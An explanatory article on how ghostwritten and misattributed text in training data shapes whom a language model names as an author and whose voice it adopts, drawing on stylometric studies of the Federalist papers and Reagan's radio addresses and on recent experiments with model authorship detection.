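# Misattributed and ghostwritten text in training data: whose voice a language model adopts

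## How a model learns to connect names with texts

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text piece by piece, after training on a very large collection of documents. Many of those documents carry an author's name, but often someone else wrote the words. Politicians deliver speeches drafted by their staff, celebrities publish memoirs written by hired writers, famous people get credit for good lines by obscure ones, and language models produce a growing share of the text on the web. The credited author of a text is the person or organization whose name it carries, and the actual writer is whoever composed it. A misattribution is any mismatch between the two, whether by agreement, error or fraud.

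For human readers, a misattribution mostly affects credit and trust, but it also affects what a language model learns. The name and the text beneath it appear together in the training data, so the model learns to predict one from the other.

### Next-token prediction and the stages of training

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the opening of a document, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that did come next more probable. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 if the probability was one in two and 2.30 if it was one in ten.

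Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts how text continues in books, news, code, forum threads and much else. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why this simple task teaches so much in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic. A model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and it needs the rules of chess to continue a chess game. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any kind of document.

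Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust it so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on 500 billion tokens and then post-trained it on about 300,000 short conversations. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Researchers studying how false statements affect a model usually fine-tune an existing one, because most can't afford to pretrain a large model from scratch.

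### Writers and characters as a by-product

The training procedure never rewards a model directly for working out who is writing. The reward comes indirectly. People differ in what they say and how they say it, so a predictor that has narrowed down the writer can narrow down the next word. If *w* stands for a possible writer, then

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(*w* | text so far) × p(next token | *w*, text so far)

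where the sum runs over all the writers who might have produced the text. The first factor is a guess about the writer, and the second is knowledge of how that writer goes on. A model need not carry out this sum explicitly, but a good predictor has to come close to its result. As Marks and colleagues put it, continuing a speech by Barack Obama takes a model of Barack Obama.

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained separate small models from scratch on eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model received the same amount of text, and one book per author was held back for testing. In all ten runs, the model trained on an author predicted that author's held-back book better than the other seven models did. The team also tested the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's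 name but which scholars now attribute to Ruth Plumly Thompson. The Thompson model predicted it better than the Baum model did, in agreement with the scholars. Telling eight novelists apart is an easy test, however. Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, fitted word representations to individual users and reduced prediction error by a more modest 4.7%.

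Much of a pretraining corpus has no label saying who wrote it, so it matters that a model can tell writers apart without labels. Andreas (2022) showed this with a toy encyclopedia in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Some of its writers believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and some believed both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without marking who wrote which. Five statements into a new article, the network's internal state revealed the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one type, the network wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. Real authors do not write lists of propositions, but the experiment isolates the mechanism. The network learned to distinguish types of author because doing so helped it predict the text.

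Such a model learns a persona, which Minder and colleagues define as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A persona may belong to a real person, a fictional character or a type. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model a large repertoire of personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Minder and colleagues describe the ordinary assistant as "the nearest available interpolation of voices" in the corpus. It is unsettled how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, leaves open whether post-training adds goals that belong to no persona, and whether the account will still hold as post-training grows longer.

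As a by-product of training, models could by 2026 identify the writers of unsigned text well enough to worry people who write anonymously. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished passage of 125 words, and it named her. It failed on friends of hers who publish little, though for one of them it named two other members of the same chat group. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,136 unsigned reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviewers' identities had never been public. Its accuracy varied with how familiar it rated each reviewer, from 76% for the most familiar to zero for those it rated as unknown.

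A model can also use this knowledge to imitate a writer. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. When they showed the comments to the model again without the name, it picked out the intended user for 45% of the accounts that it both called familiar and could identify from real comments. It never did so for accounts it neither knew nor could identify. The model was judging its own imitations, so a human reader might not be fooled. Subject matter, as well as style, helps the model identify an author. Opus 5.5 could name an author for 12% of a set of recent papers from topic keywords alone, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

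### Two kinds of evidence about an author

A corpus can hold two kinds of evidence about an author, N. The first is statements that N wrote a given text, found in sources such as biographies, library catalogues and news stories. The second is the texts that carry N's name, from which a model can learn how N supposedly writes. A text with a byline provides both, since the byline is itself a statement that N wrote the text.

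A byline doesn't have to be honest to help a model predict text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested this with a related label, the web address. Placing each document's address before its text reduced the amount of data the model needed. The benefit remained when the researchers replaced each address with a meaningless random string, using the same string every time that address appeared, so the label had helped by grouping documents that belonged together. Not every label does this. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared three kinds and found that addresses reduced prediction error from the start of training, while quality scores and topic tags made no noticeable difference. An address is not a byline, but a byline very likely helps in the same way. If one ghostwriter drafts everything a senator signs, the senator's name groups those texts, and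 a model can learn to associate the ghostwriter's habits with that name.

The name also matters after training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, a model trained with labels predicted much better when the label was present at test time, and no better than an ordinary model when it was absent. When a user asks a model to write as the senator, the request supplies such a label.

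### A worked example: N and the ghostwriter G

Suppose that a corpus contains 100 texts signed by a public figure, N. A ghostwriter, G, drafted 80 of them, and N wrote the other 20. The corpus also contains 510 documents about who wrote one speech, X. N is named as the writer in 500 of them, and G in the other 10. An idealised predictor only reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

If someone asks the predictor who wrote X, it outputs N with probability 500/510, or about 98%. If someone then asks it to write a new speech as N, the relevant evidence is the 100 signed texts, and the predictor starts out in G's manner with probability 80%.

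As the speech goes on, the balance usually tips further. Say that G uses a certain opening phrase in 30% of drafts and N uses it in 5%. If the phrase turns up, the probability that the text is in G's manner rises to

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.25 = 96%

An equally strong piece of evidence for N, such as a phrase N habitually uses, would raise N's probability only to 60%, because it starts so much lower. The predictor therefore attributes the speech to N but writes mostly in G's style.

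One of the two results can also change without the other. Suppose that a newspaper exposes the arrangement and 1,490 new documents name G as the writer of X. The predictor now answers N only 25% of the time (500 out of 2,000), but the 100 signed texts have not changed, so a speech it writes in N's name is still mostly in G's voice. When the predictor instead has to infer a name from a text, it will take an unsigned new text by G for one of N's if G never publishes under G's own name.

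This account is simplified. A skilled ghostwriter tries to sound like the client, so G's drafts would not be purely in G's own style. Real models also don't simply count examples. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model on 40 false facts and found that repetition increased belief, but with steeply diminishing returns. The model's rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 documents and only 32% with 500.

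Some documents also influence a model more than others. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that models tend to follow the more formal and better-spelled of two conflicting texts. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models learned to repeat whichever of two conflicting sources had more often been right elsewhere in the training data. A respected name alone may have much less effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) rewrote the documents it used to implant false facts, replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones or removing them altogether, and the model's beliefs hardly changed. Models most likely give a source more weight when they have evidence that it has been accurate, and prestige adds much less.

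There is little reason to expect training to filter out false bylines as noise. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only counted how often each solution appeared would therefore give the correct one half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, showing no preference for it. The byline on ghostwritten text is wrong in the same way every time, so it is much more like an error that follows a false rule than a random one.

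Statements about a name can also change how a model writes under that name. In another experiment from *Taken out of context*, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. A sufficiently well-known statement that G wrote N's speeches might therefore change how a model writes as N, an effect that the idealised predictor would not show.

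### Five kinds of misattribution

Misattributions differ in who agreed to them and in what they leave behind in a corpus.

- Ghostwriting by agreement: H. P. Lovecraft wrote a story for *Weird Tales* in the 1920s that carried the name of the escape artist Harry Houdini.
- Error: a columnist's joke passes from website to website until it stands under Mark Twain's name.
- Forgery: a dealer composes a letter and sells it as Abraham Lincoln's.
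- A missing name: a referee sends a conference an unsigned review.
- Machine text under a human's or another model's name: a public figure signs an opinion piece that a chatbot wrote.

Ghostwriting is most likely to change the voice a model associates with a name, because it can put hundreds of pages by one writer under another person's name. US law may even support that attribution, since its rule on work made for hire treats an employer as the author of what its staff write. A misattributed quotation is usually only a sentence or two, too short to alter anyone's style, but thousands of copies can determine whom a model names as its source. A forger tries to imitate the supposed author, so the better the forgery, the less it changes the voice. When a text has no name attached, a model may supply one, as it did for the conference reviewers.

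*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022, after correcting for detection errors. Many of these pages name no author, so the figure doesn't measure how common false bylines are. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. It audited 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, and a detector flagged about 9% as at least partly machine-written. In a hand check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed using AI. Detectors also confuse one model's text with another's. The strongest detectors that Desai and colleagues tested attributed nearly all the text written by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude.

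### Three questions

Three things about a model are worth checking for any misattributed text. The first is its attribution belief, which is whom it names, across different wordings of the question, when asked who wrote or said the words. The second is whose voice it uses when it writes as the credited author. Voice here means the measurable manner of a text (its word choice, rhythm and habitual phrases), as distinct from the opinions in it. The third is source citation, which is the author, outlet or document the model names as the origin when it uses the words or the claim in its own answer.

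## The Federalist Papers: identifying a writer from style

Stylometry is the measurement of style, and scholars use it mostly to work out who wrote a text. It relies on habits that writers hardly notice, such as how often they use certain common words. Its best-known success came with the *Federalist* papers, a series of political essays from the 1780s.

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 of the essays in newspapers in 1787 and 1788, all under the name "Publius", to persuade the citizens of New York to ratify the US Constitution. Scholars generally agree that Jay wrote five, Hamilton 43 and Madison 14, and that Hamilton and Madison both had a hand in three more. The other 12 are disputed. Lists attributed to Hamilton credit them to him, while Madison's own list credits them to Madison. The Hamilton lists appeared after his death, and Madison published his a decade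 later. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, suggest that both men were slow to claim their essays because some of the essays argued against positions they later took.

The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace wanted a hard case on which to compare methods. They assigned all 12 disputed essays to Madison and gave the full account in a book, *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964).

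### Why common words work best

Sentence length did not help distinguish Hamilton from Madison, since Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Most words are also unreliable clues, because how often they appear depends on the subject. For example, "war" never appears in 23 of the 48 Hamilton papers that Mosteller and Wallace counted, but in one it appears at least 14 times per 1,000 words.

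Function words, such as "of", "by", "to" and "upon", depend much less on the subject than content words do, because a writer needs them whatever the topic. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, adds that common words are useful because they occur often enough to give reliable counts and reflect habits that authors do not consciously control.

In one analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose words using half of the papers of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. A group of more meaningful words, including "innovation" and "vigor", separated the two authors by 2.7 standard deviations in the first half but only 0.9 in the second. The word "upon" separated them slightly better in the second half than in the first.

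### How much one word can prove

Of the words tested, "upon" best distinguished Hamilton from Madison. Hamilton used it about 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. At those rates, Hamilton would use it about six times on average in a 2,000-word essay, and Madison about once in three essays of that length.

Suppose that a disputed essay of that length contains no "upon" at all. The simplest model of word counts is the Poisson distribution, which treats each occurrence as independent and the underlying rate as constant. Under it, the probability of seeing none is e raised to minus the expected count:

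- Hamilton: e^(−6) = 0.0025
- Madison: e^(−1/3) = 0.72

If "upon" never appears, the ratio is about 290 to 1 in Madison's favour (270 to 1 if one rounds his rate up to 0.2 per 1,000 words). Each "upon" multiplies the odds for Hamilton by 18, the ratio of the two writers' rates. One occurrence therefore reduces Madison's lead to 16 to 1, and two make the odds roughly even.

Bayes' theorem combines this evidence with whatever a historian believed beforehand:

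final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio in the example is 290. If words occur independently, the ratios for different words multiply, so many weak clues can together provide strong evidence. Words are not quite independent, and Mosteller and Wallace estimated that the logarithm of the odds should be reduced by about 9% to account for this.

A more serious weakness of the Poisson model is that it assumes an author uses a word at a constant rate. An author who uses a word once often uses it again soon after, and may use it heavily in one essay and hardly at all in the next. Mosteller and Wallace therefore used the negative binomial distribution, which lets the rate change from piece to piece. If λ is the expected count, the Poisson distribution has variance λ, and the negative binomial has variance λ(1 + λ/κ), where a small κ means a lot of clustering. The probability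 that a word never appears becomes (1 + λ/κ)^(−κ). With κ set at 4 for illustration, Hamilton's chance of writing 2,000 words without "upon" rises from 0.0025 to 0.026, and the odds for Madison fall from 290 to 1 to about 28 to 1.

Clustering made an even larger difference for some words in the real data. Madison used "according" unusually often in No. 39, which everyone accepts as his. That word alone gave odds of nearly 14,000 to 1 for Madison under the Poisson model, but only 12 to 1 under the negative binomial.

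The final analysis used the rates of 30 words, estimated from about 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. Under the negative binomial and one typical set of starting assumptions, it assigned all 98 papers of known authorship to the correct writer. This was a lenient test because the same papers had supplied the rates, but the simpler analysis also separated the two writers completely on held-back papers. The final analysis attributed all 12 disputed essays to Madison. After corrections, the odds in his favor were 80 to 1 for No. 55 and 800 to 1 for No. 56, the two weakest cases. The simpler analysis had slightly favored Hamilton for No. 55. To the statisticians' surprise, eight very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together contributed more than "upon" did.

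### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace needed a probability model for every word. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published a much simpler method, called Delta, that works with any number of candidates. *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* defines it as an average of differences between standardised word frequencies.

1. Collect texts by the candidates and list the most frequent words in the whole collection.
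2. Work out how often each word occurs in each text, per 1,000 words.
3. Standardise each frequency by subtracting the collection's average for that word and dividing by its standard deviation. The result, a z-score, is 0 for average use and 1 for use that is one standard deviation above average.
4. For each word, take the difference between the disputed text's z-score and a candidate's, ignoring the sign.
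5. Average these differences over all the words, and pick the candidate with the smallest average.

An invented example with three words and two candidates, A and B, gives the idea. The z-scores are in brackets.

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Disputed text | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (5) | 65 (1.0) | 55 (−1.0) | 64 (0.8) |
| to | 30 (4) | 28 (−0.5) | 34 (1.0) | 30 (0.0) |
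| by | 8 (2) | 11 (1.5) | 7 (−0.5) | 12 (2.0) |

The differences from A are 2.0, 1.5 and 2.0, so A's Delta is 1.83. The differences from B are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so B's Delta is 0.40 and the method picks B. Without the third step, "the" would dominate the result just because it is so common.

In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and Jannidis investigated why the frequencies of common words can identify a writer. They found that the overall pattern of which common words a writer uses more or less often than average matters more than the size of those differences or any particular word.

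### When style misleads

Some candidate always has the smallest Delta, whether or not the real writer is among the candidates. *Stylometry and the Voice of Hildegard* compares attribution to a police line-up, which can identify the culprit only if the culprit is in it. Mosteller and Wallace had good historical grounds for considering only two candidates. Someone who suspects a ghostwriter often has no list of likely writers, and an attribution method will then return the closest of whatever candidates are tested.

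Genre is another problem, since the same person writes differently in a speech, a letter and a legal brief. Even the use of some function words varies with genre, and Mosteller and Wallace warned specifically against relying on pronouns and auxiliary verbs.

Editors also change the words used to identify a writer. Hamilton added a "whilst" to No. 51 when preparing a book edition, although the word is typical of Madison. The same edition dropped an "upon" from No. 58, and restoring it reduces the odds for Madison by a factor of 16. No other listed change had as large an effect, and the odds still favoured Madison. But *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* cites one editor's description of nearly a thousand small changes to the text, and criticises the choice of comparison texts in the original study and its successors.

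If two people wrote a text together, the question of which one wrote it may have no good answer. Mosteller and Wallace considered whether Madison had heavily revised drafts by Hamilton. They thought it unlikely, because Madison would have had to change an enormous number of small words to produce the rates at which they appear. No. 20, one of the three joint papers, still puzzled them. Madison's notes suggest that much of it came from Sir William Temple, a seventeenth-century diplomat, so a third person's habits may be mixed in. Some scholars still regard many of the 12 disputed essays as collaborations. Given such possibilities, Mosteller and Wallace thought that odds of even thousands to one might be "a bit extreme".

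For ghostwritten text, the main difficulty is deliberate imitation. Nerbonne reports some optimism that forgers can be identified by their use of common words, which is very hard to control. But a good ghostwriter has more practice than most forgers and often has the client's help. Researchers who later applied similar methods to Ronald Reagan's radio addresses had to distinguish his writing from that of aides who wrote to suit his voice.

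### What a model registers and what it answers

Language models pick up the same regularities as they learn to predict text, but they may not be able to use them to answer a question about authorship. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this with the task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, which is simpler than naming an author.

The study used six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each in its base and post-trained versions. The German texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words each, 103 segments of newspaper articles, and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each set paired human writing with AI writing on the same topics. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study, and the newspaper articles had apparently never been available in digital form, so the models are unlikely to have memorised either.

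Laubrock measured how much the models' internal states revealed about who wrote each text by training a probe, a simple classifier, on those states and testing whether it could separate human from AI texts it had not seen. Laubrock also measured each model's own answer to the question of who wrote the text, using the probabilities it gave to the German words for "human" and "AI". These probabilities show which way the model leans even when it always picks the same word.

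The score for both is d′ ("d-prime"), which is 0 at chance. At 1, a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text about 76% of the time. A negative value means that human texts tend to get the higher "AI" score. The table gives the median for the probes and the average over the six models for the answers, which were all to the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Probe on internal states | Answers, base models | Answers after post-training |
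|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The internal states therefore held much information about authorship, but the answers barely reflected it. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the cues were largely the kind Mosteller and Wallace had counted.

In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. But this bias cannot explain a negative d′, because a general preference for "human" shifts every text equally without changing their order. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and difficult prose as signs of AI in the chat messages, where these features were poor indicators.

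Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), with drops in 14 of 18 comparisons. The drop varied a good deal with the model and the wording of the prompt. In the models with published intermediate versions, most of the drop happened during the first stage of post-training, when a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Putting 16 correctly labelled examples before each text improved most models' answers but did not close the gap between base and post-trained versions.

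Laubrock also looked for where in the model the damage occurs. A model computes an internal state for every token in the prompt, and information about a text reaches the answer through the tokens that come after it, including the question. The base version of one model, Apertus, scored 0.43 on the textbook summaries. When Laubrock replaced its states for the text, halfway through the network, with those from the version after the first stage of post-training, the score stayed at 0.43. Replacing the states for the question instead lowered it to −0.42. By that depth, post-training had mainly changed how the model used the text when processing the question. The results were less clear-cut in earlier layers, where Apertus's states for the text also carried part of the change.

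Post-training can also improve judgments. Some base models failed to judge correctly whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, although probes could read the right answer from their internal states. Post-training raised Apertus's score on these statements from −0.88 to a perfect score. A likely reason is that post-training gives models practice at judging truth. OLMo 2's post-training data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but Laubrock's search found none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

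To test that explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts correctly labelled as human or AI. Its score on the newspaper segments rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 after the same training with random labels. Its score reached 1.39 on the textbook summaries but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. The drop reflects the old problem of genre, since some features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat.

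These were small models, and all the texts were in German. In pilot work with the chat messages, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also labeled very few messages as AI-written, even among those they had written themselves, but Opus 4.6's confidence ratings tended to rank the messages in the right order. Larger models may therefore have a milder form of the same gap.

### Formal prose and a seventeen-year-old

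Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found a similar reliance on misleading cues in much larger models. A boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45 had each answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The boy's answer was the most formal and guarded, and the man's was a joke about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender, and guessing would get a third right.

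Claude Fable 5 got 94% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. The other three, Grok 4.5 (35%), GPT-4o (25%) and DeepSeek V4 (23%), did no better than guessing. DeepSeek attributed the boy's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 trials, and its average confidence was 88%. After it was given the correct answer, its responses often cited a reliance on stereotypes, but it was no more reliable in separate sessions.

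The task was much harder without the list of candidates, so the models' strong results on the matching task had depended partly on having it. When they had to estimate the boy's age without a list, Claude Fable 5 came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, only 26% of the time. Gemini did best, at 33%, and the three weakest models never succeeded.

What the models were told also affected their accuracy. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology final cut its accuracy from 94% to 69%. Reminding GPT-5.6 Sol that people adapt their writing to their audience raised its accuracy from 63% to 84%. The study used only three short texts and had no human comparison, so it does not establish how common such errors are, but it does show that a capable model can confuse a text's register with its writer's identity.

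### Identifying machine ghostwriters

Language models have ghostwritten some books now on sale, and researchers have built specialised classifiers to identify which model wrote them. For *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models write 325 books, averaging about 49,000 words. They scored each method using macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed attributions.

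With at least ten training books per model, a classifier based on short sequences of words or characters scored 0.96, and 0.92 on genres absent from its training data. But a real investigator may face a book by a model missing from the training set, and should then name nobody. On that test, the same classifier scored 0.28 and the best method scored 0.58.

That method, called TRACE, runs the book through GPT-2, a small older model, and records how uncertain GPT-2 is about each next token. The way this uncertainty rises and falls from token to token serves as the book's fingerprint. TRACE also correctly attributed none of the books by ten human authors to any of the models. Its advantage over other methods was clearest with only three to five training books per model.

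*MULTIGHOSTBENCH* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 928 books by five models in six languages. No method was best in every test. The best classifier often scored close to perfect when it had enough training books in the language being tested. When trained on one language and tested on another, methods based on word sequences mostly scored near zero, while some neural classifiers kept part of their ability. The models have recognisable styles, but identifying which model wrote a text still depends heavily on having the right candidates and comparable texts.

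### Could a model notice a false byline?

In a favourable case, style alone could show that a byline is probably false. Suppose that 99 bylines in 100 are correct, and that a 2,000-word essay signed by Hamilton contains no "upon". The odds start at 99 to 1 for Hamilton. Under the Poisson model, the word's absence is 290 times as likely if Madison wrote the essay, so the byline is about three times as likely to be false as true. With the clustering assumed earlier, the absence is only 28 times as likely, and the byline is still more likely to be true unless other words also point to Madison. The calculation also depends on knowing that Madison is the alternative, because an unknown ghostwriter's habits can't be compared with Hamilton's.

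Long-standing ghostwriting is much harder to notice because the comparison texts are also ghostwritten. In the earlier example of N and the ghostwriter G, a new text by G would look normal under N's name, and a rare text that N wrote might look like a fake. Style can still reveal a change of writer, such as a new speechwriter or a columnist who has started using a chatbot.

A model may detect a mismatch without reporting it. Laubrock's experiments found this gap for human and AI authorship, and they also suggest that a byline could widen it. Laubrock told the models what share of the texts an AI had written, and changed the stated share from 20% to 80%. By Bayes' theorem, that should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. The base models reacted less strongly than this, and five of the six post-trained models reacted more strongly, although the size of their reaction depended on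 the wording. A byline is also a statement in the prompt about who wrote the text, so an assistant may well give it too much weight.

None of these experiments attached a false name to a text to test whether a model would point out the mismatch. The strongest models could probably do this better than the small ones Laubrock studied, since they can name some living writers from a paragraph when asked. If a writer is well represented in the training data, asking the model directly whether the style fits the name has a reasonable chance of producing a useful answer. A model asked only to summarize a signed article will most likely repeat the byline as fact.

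## Ronald Reagan's radio addresses: imitating a speaker whose words others drafted

After finishing his second term as governor of California in January 1975, Ronald Reagan began recording radio commentaries on taxes, energy, defence and other public issues. Each lasted about three minutes, and around 300 stations carried them to between 20 and 30 million listeners. He had delivered more than 1,000 by October 1979, when he was preparing to run for president.

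The political scientist Kiron Skinner found hundreds of Reagan's radio scripts in his own handwriting. A selection published in 2001 astonished many scholars, since many people had believed that Reagan mainly delivered other people's ideas. But about a third of the broadcasts had no handwritten draft. *Who Wrote Ronald Reagan's Radio Addresses?* (Airoldi, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used statistics to work out who had drafted those.

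### Who drafted the broadcasts

The team had the text of 1,032 addresses.

| Evidence about the drafter | Addresses |
|---|---|
| A draft in Reagan's handwriting | 679 |
| Archives show that an aide drafted it | 39 |
| No direct evidence | 314 |

Two of the 314 addresses consisted almost entirely of quotations, so the analysis covered 312. The most likely author other than Reagan was Peter Hannaford, his main collaborator on the broadcasts, but the archives linked only 12 scripts to him. So the team added 30 newspaper columns that Hannaford had drafted for Reagan. Most of the sample of Hannaford's writing had therefore first appeared under Reagan's name.

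Like Mosteller and Wallace in their study of the *Federalist* papers, the team relied mostly on common words. It also tried short sequences of words and 21 "semantic features", which are groups of phrases with a similar effect on the audience, such as phrases that place events in the past. To choose words, the researchers scored how unevenly two writers used each one. If one writer used a word x₁ times and the other used it x₂ times, the score is

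Δ² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (x₁ + x₂)

If Reagan used a word 40 times and Hannaford used it 10 times in equal amounts of text, the score is 900/50, or 18. If the counts are 26 and 24, the score is 4/50, or 0.08, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. To avoid keeping words that differed only by chance, the team chose words using the broadcasts of 1975 to 1977, then dropped those that failed the same test on the broadcasts of 1978 and 1979.

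Spelling, punctuation and abbreviations at first seemed to identify Reagan's scripts perfectly. The researchers stopped using these clues after they went back to the original documents and found that Reagan spelled inconsistently and that typists in two different offices had often changed his spelling. A language model that learns from the typed scripts can't compare them with the originals, so it would learn the typists' habits as part of Reagan's style.

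The team had far more text by Reagan than by anyone else, which biased some of the methods toward him. One standard classifier correctly identified 98% of Reagan's texts but only 61% of Hannaford's. A simpler one, which treats each word as independent evidence, identified 91% of Reagan's and 92% of Hannaford's. The negative binomial model, which allows for the way words cluster, gave the best results. It correctly attributed more than 90% of the texts that the team had held back from training.

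Airoldi and colleagues concluded that Reagan had drafted 167 of the 312 uncertain addresses and that aides had helped to prepare the other 145. By that count, including the scripts of known origin, Reagan drafted 846 of the 1,030 addresses, or 82%. A model trained only on these broadcasts would therefore learn mostly Reagan's own style, unlike in the earlier example of N and the ghostwriter G.

The team's main models agreed on who drafted 289 of the 312 addresses, but the full set of methods agreed on only 135. The size of the odds also depended heavily on the model. For the address "Rocky's Story", the negative binomial model gave odds of 37 to 1 that Reagan drafted it, the Poisson model gave 1.6 million to 1, and the semantic features gave only 1.3 to 1. The semantic features generally separated the writers poorly, perhaps because the aides had learned how Reagan addressed an audience without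 picking up all his small verbal habits.

Airoldi, Fienberg and Skinner (2007) report in *Whose Ideas?* that three more handwritten drafts turned up after the analysis, and that the models had correctly attributed all three to Reagan. But new drafts in Reagan's hand can only confirm attributions to Reagan, so the 145 addresses credited to aides remain less certain. The same article suggests that Reagan may not have had a scriptwriter even as president. That goes well beyond the evidence, which ends in 1979 and includes many scripts attributed to aides.

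### What "write as Reagan" could mean

Someone who asks a model to write as Reagan could want any of three things. The first is Reagan's own prose, as in the handwritten drafts. The second is the public voice he and his staff built together, which includes everything he delivered, whoever drafted it. The third is a stereotype drawn from what others have written about him.

The word counts give some idea of how Reagan's own prose differed from his aides'. He preferred "over and over" where they preferred "continuously". Phrases such as "if we" and "I'd like to" were typical of him. He seldom named his opponent Jimmy Carter, and instead criticised "the government". A good imitation of Reagan himself would reproduce these habits, including the dull ones, about as often as he did. An imitation of his public voice would mix them with Hannaford's.

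The stereotype of Reagan's style is what people remember, such as the jokes, the homely stories and the "shining city on a hill". Much of it is accurate, but a writer can reproduce all of it without having any of his smaller habits. It can also mislead experts. When Airoldi and colleagues read "Rocky's Story" to check their result, they thought it sounded like "quintessential Reagan". An aide imitating Reagan might well have chosen the same story, so its theme is weak evidence about who drafted it.

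There is a good argument that a model should imitate Reagan's public voice. He chose his staff, accepted their drafts, read them out under his own name and took the political consequences. His listeners knew him through those broadcasts, and someone who asks for a speech in his style presumably wants what they heard. An imitation based only on the handwritten drafts might be closer to the man but less like the public figure, and it would leave out words he had adopted as his own.

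This argument fails when the request is for Reagan's private reasoning. Suppose a student asks a model to reason as Reagan about whether the United States should give up missile defence. A script he approved shows what he was willing to say in public, but not how he reached that view or what doubts he had. If an aide drafted it, the reasoning may be the aide's, in which case a model that draws on the script would present that reasoning in the first person as Reagan's own.

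Whether Reagan or an aide drafted an address also matters to historians. Ten of the uncertain addresses that the models attribute to Reagan discuss nuclear deterrence or arms-limitation talks. Airoldi and colleagues treat them as evidence that he was committed to reducing nuclear arms before he became president. If an aide had drafted them, they would still show that Reagan was willing to take that position publicly, but would be much weaker evidence of where the idea came from.

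Reagan probably agreed with the reasoning he read out, but a three-minute commentary gives the reasons most likely to persuade its listeners, which may not be the ones that persuaded him. The handwritten drafts have the same weakness, since he wrote them for broadcast. Private letters are better evidence, though people write those for an audience too. A model writing a speech as Reagan can reasonably default to his public voice. When asked for his private reasoning, it should rely on the handwritten drafts and letters where it can, and tell the user that it is guessing.

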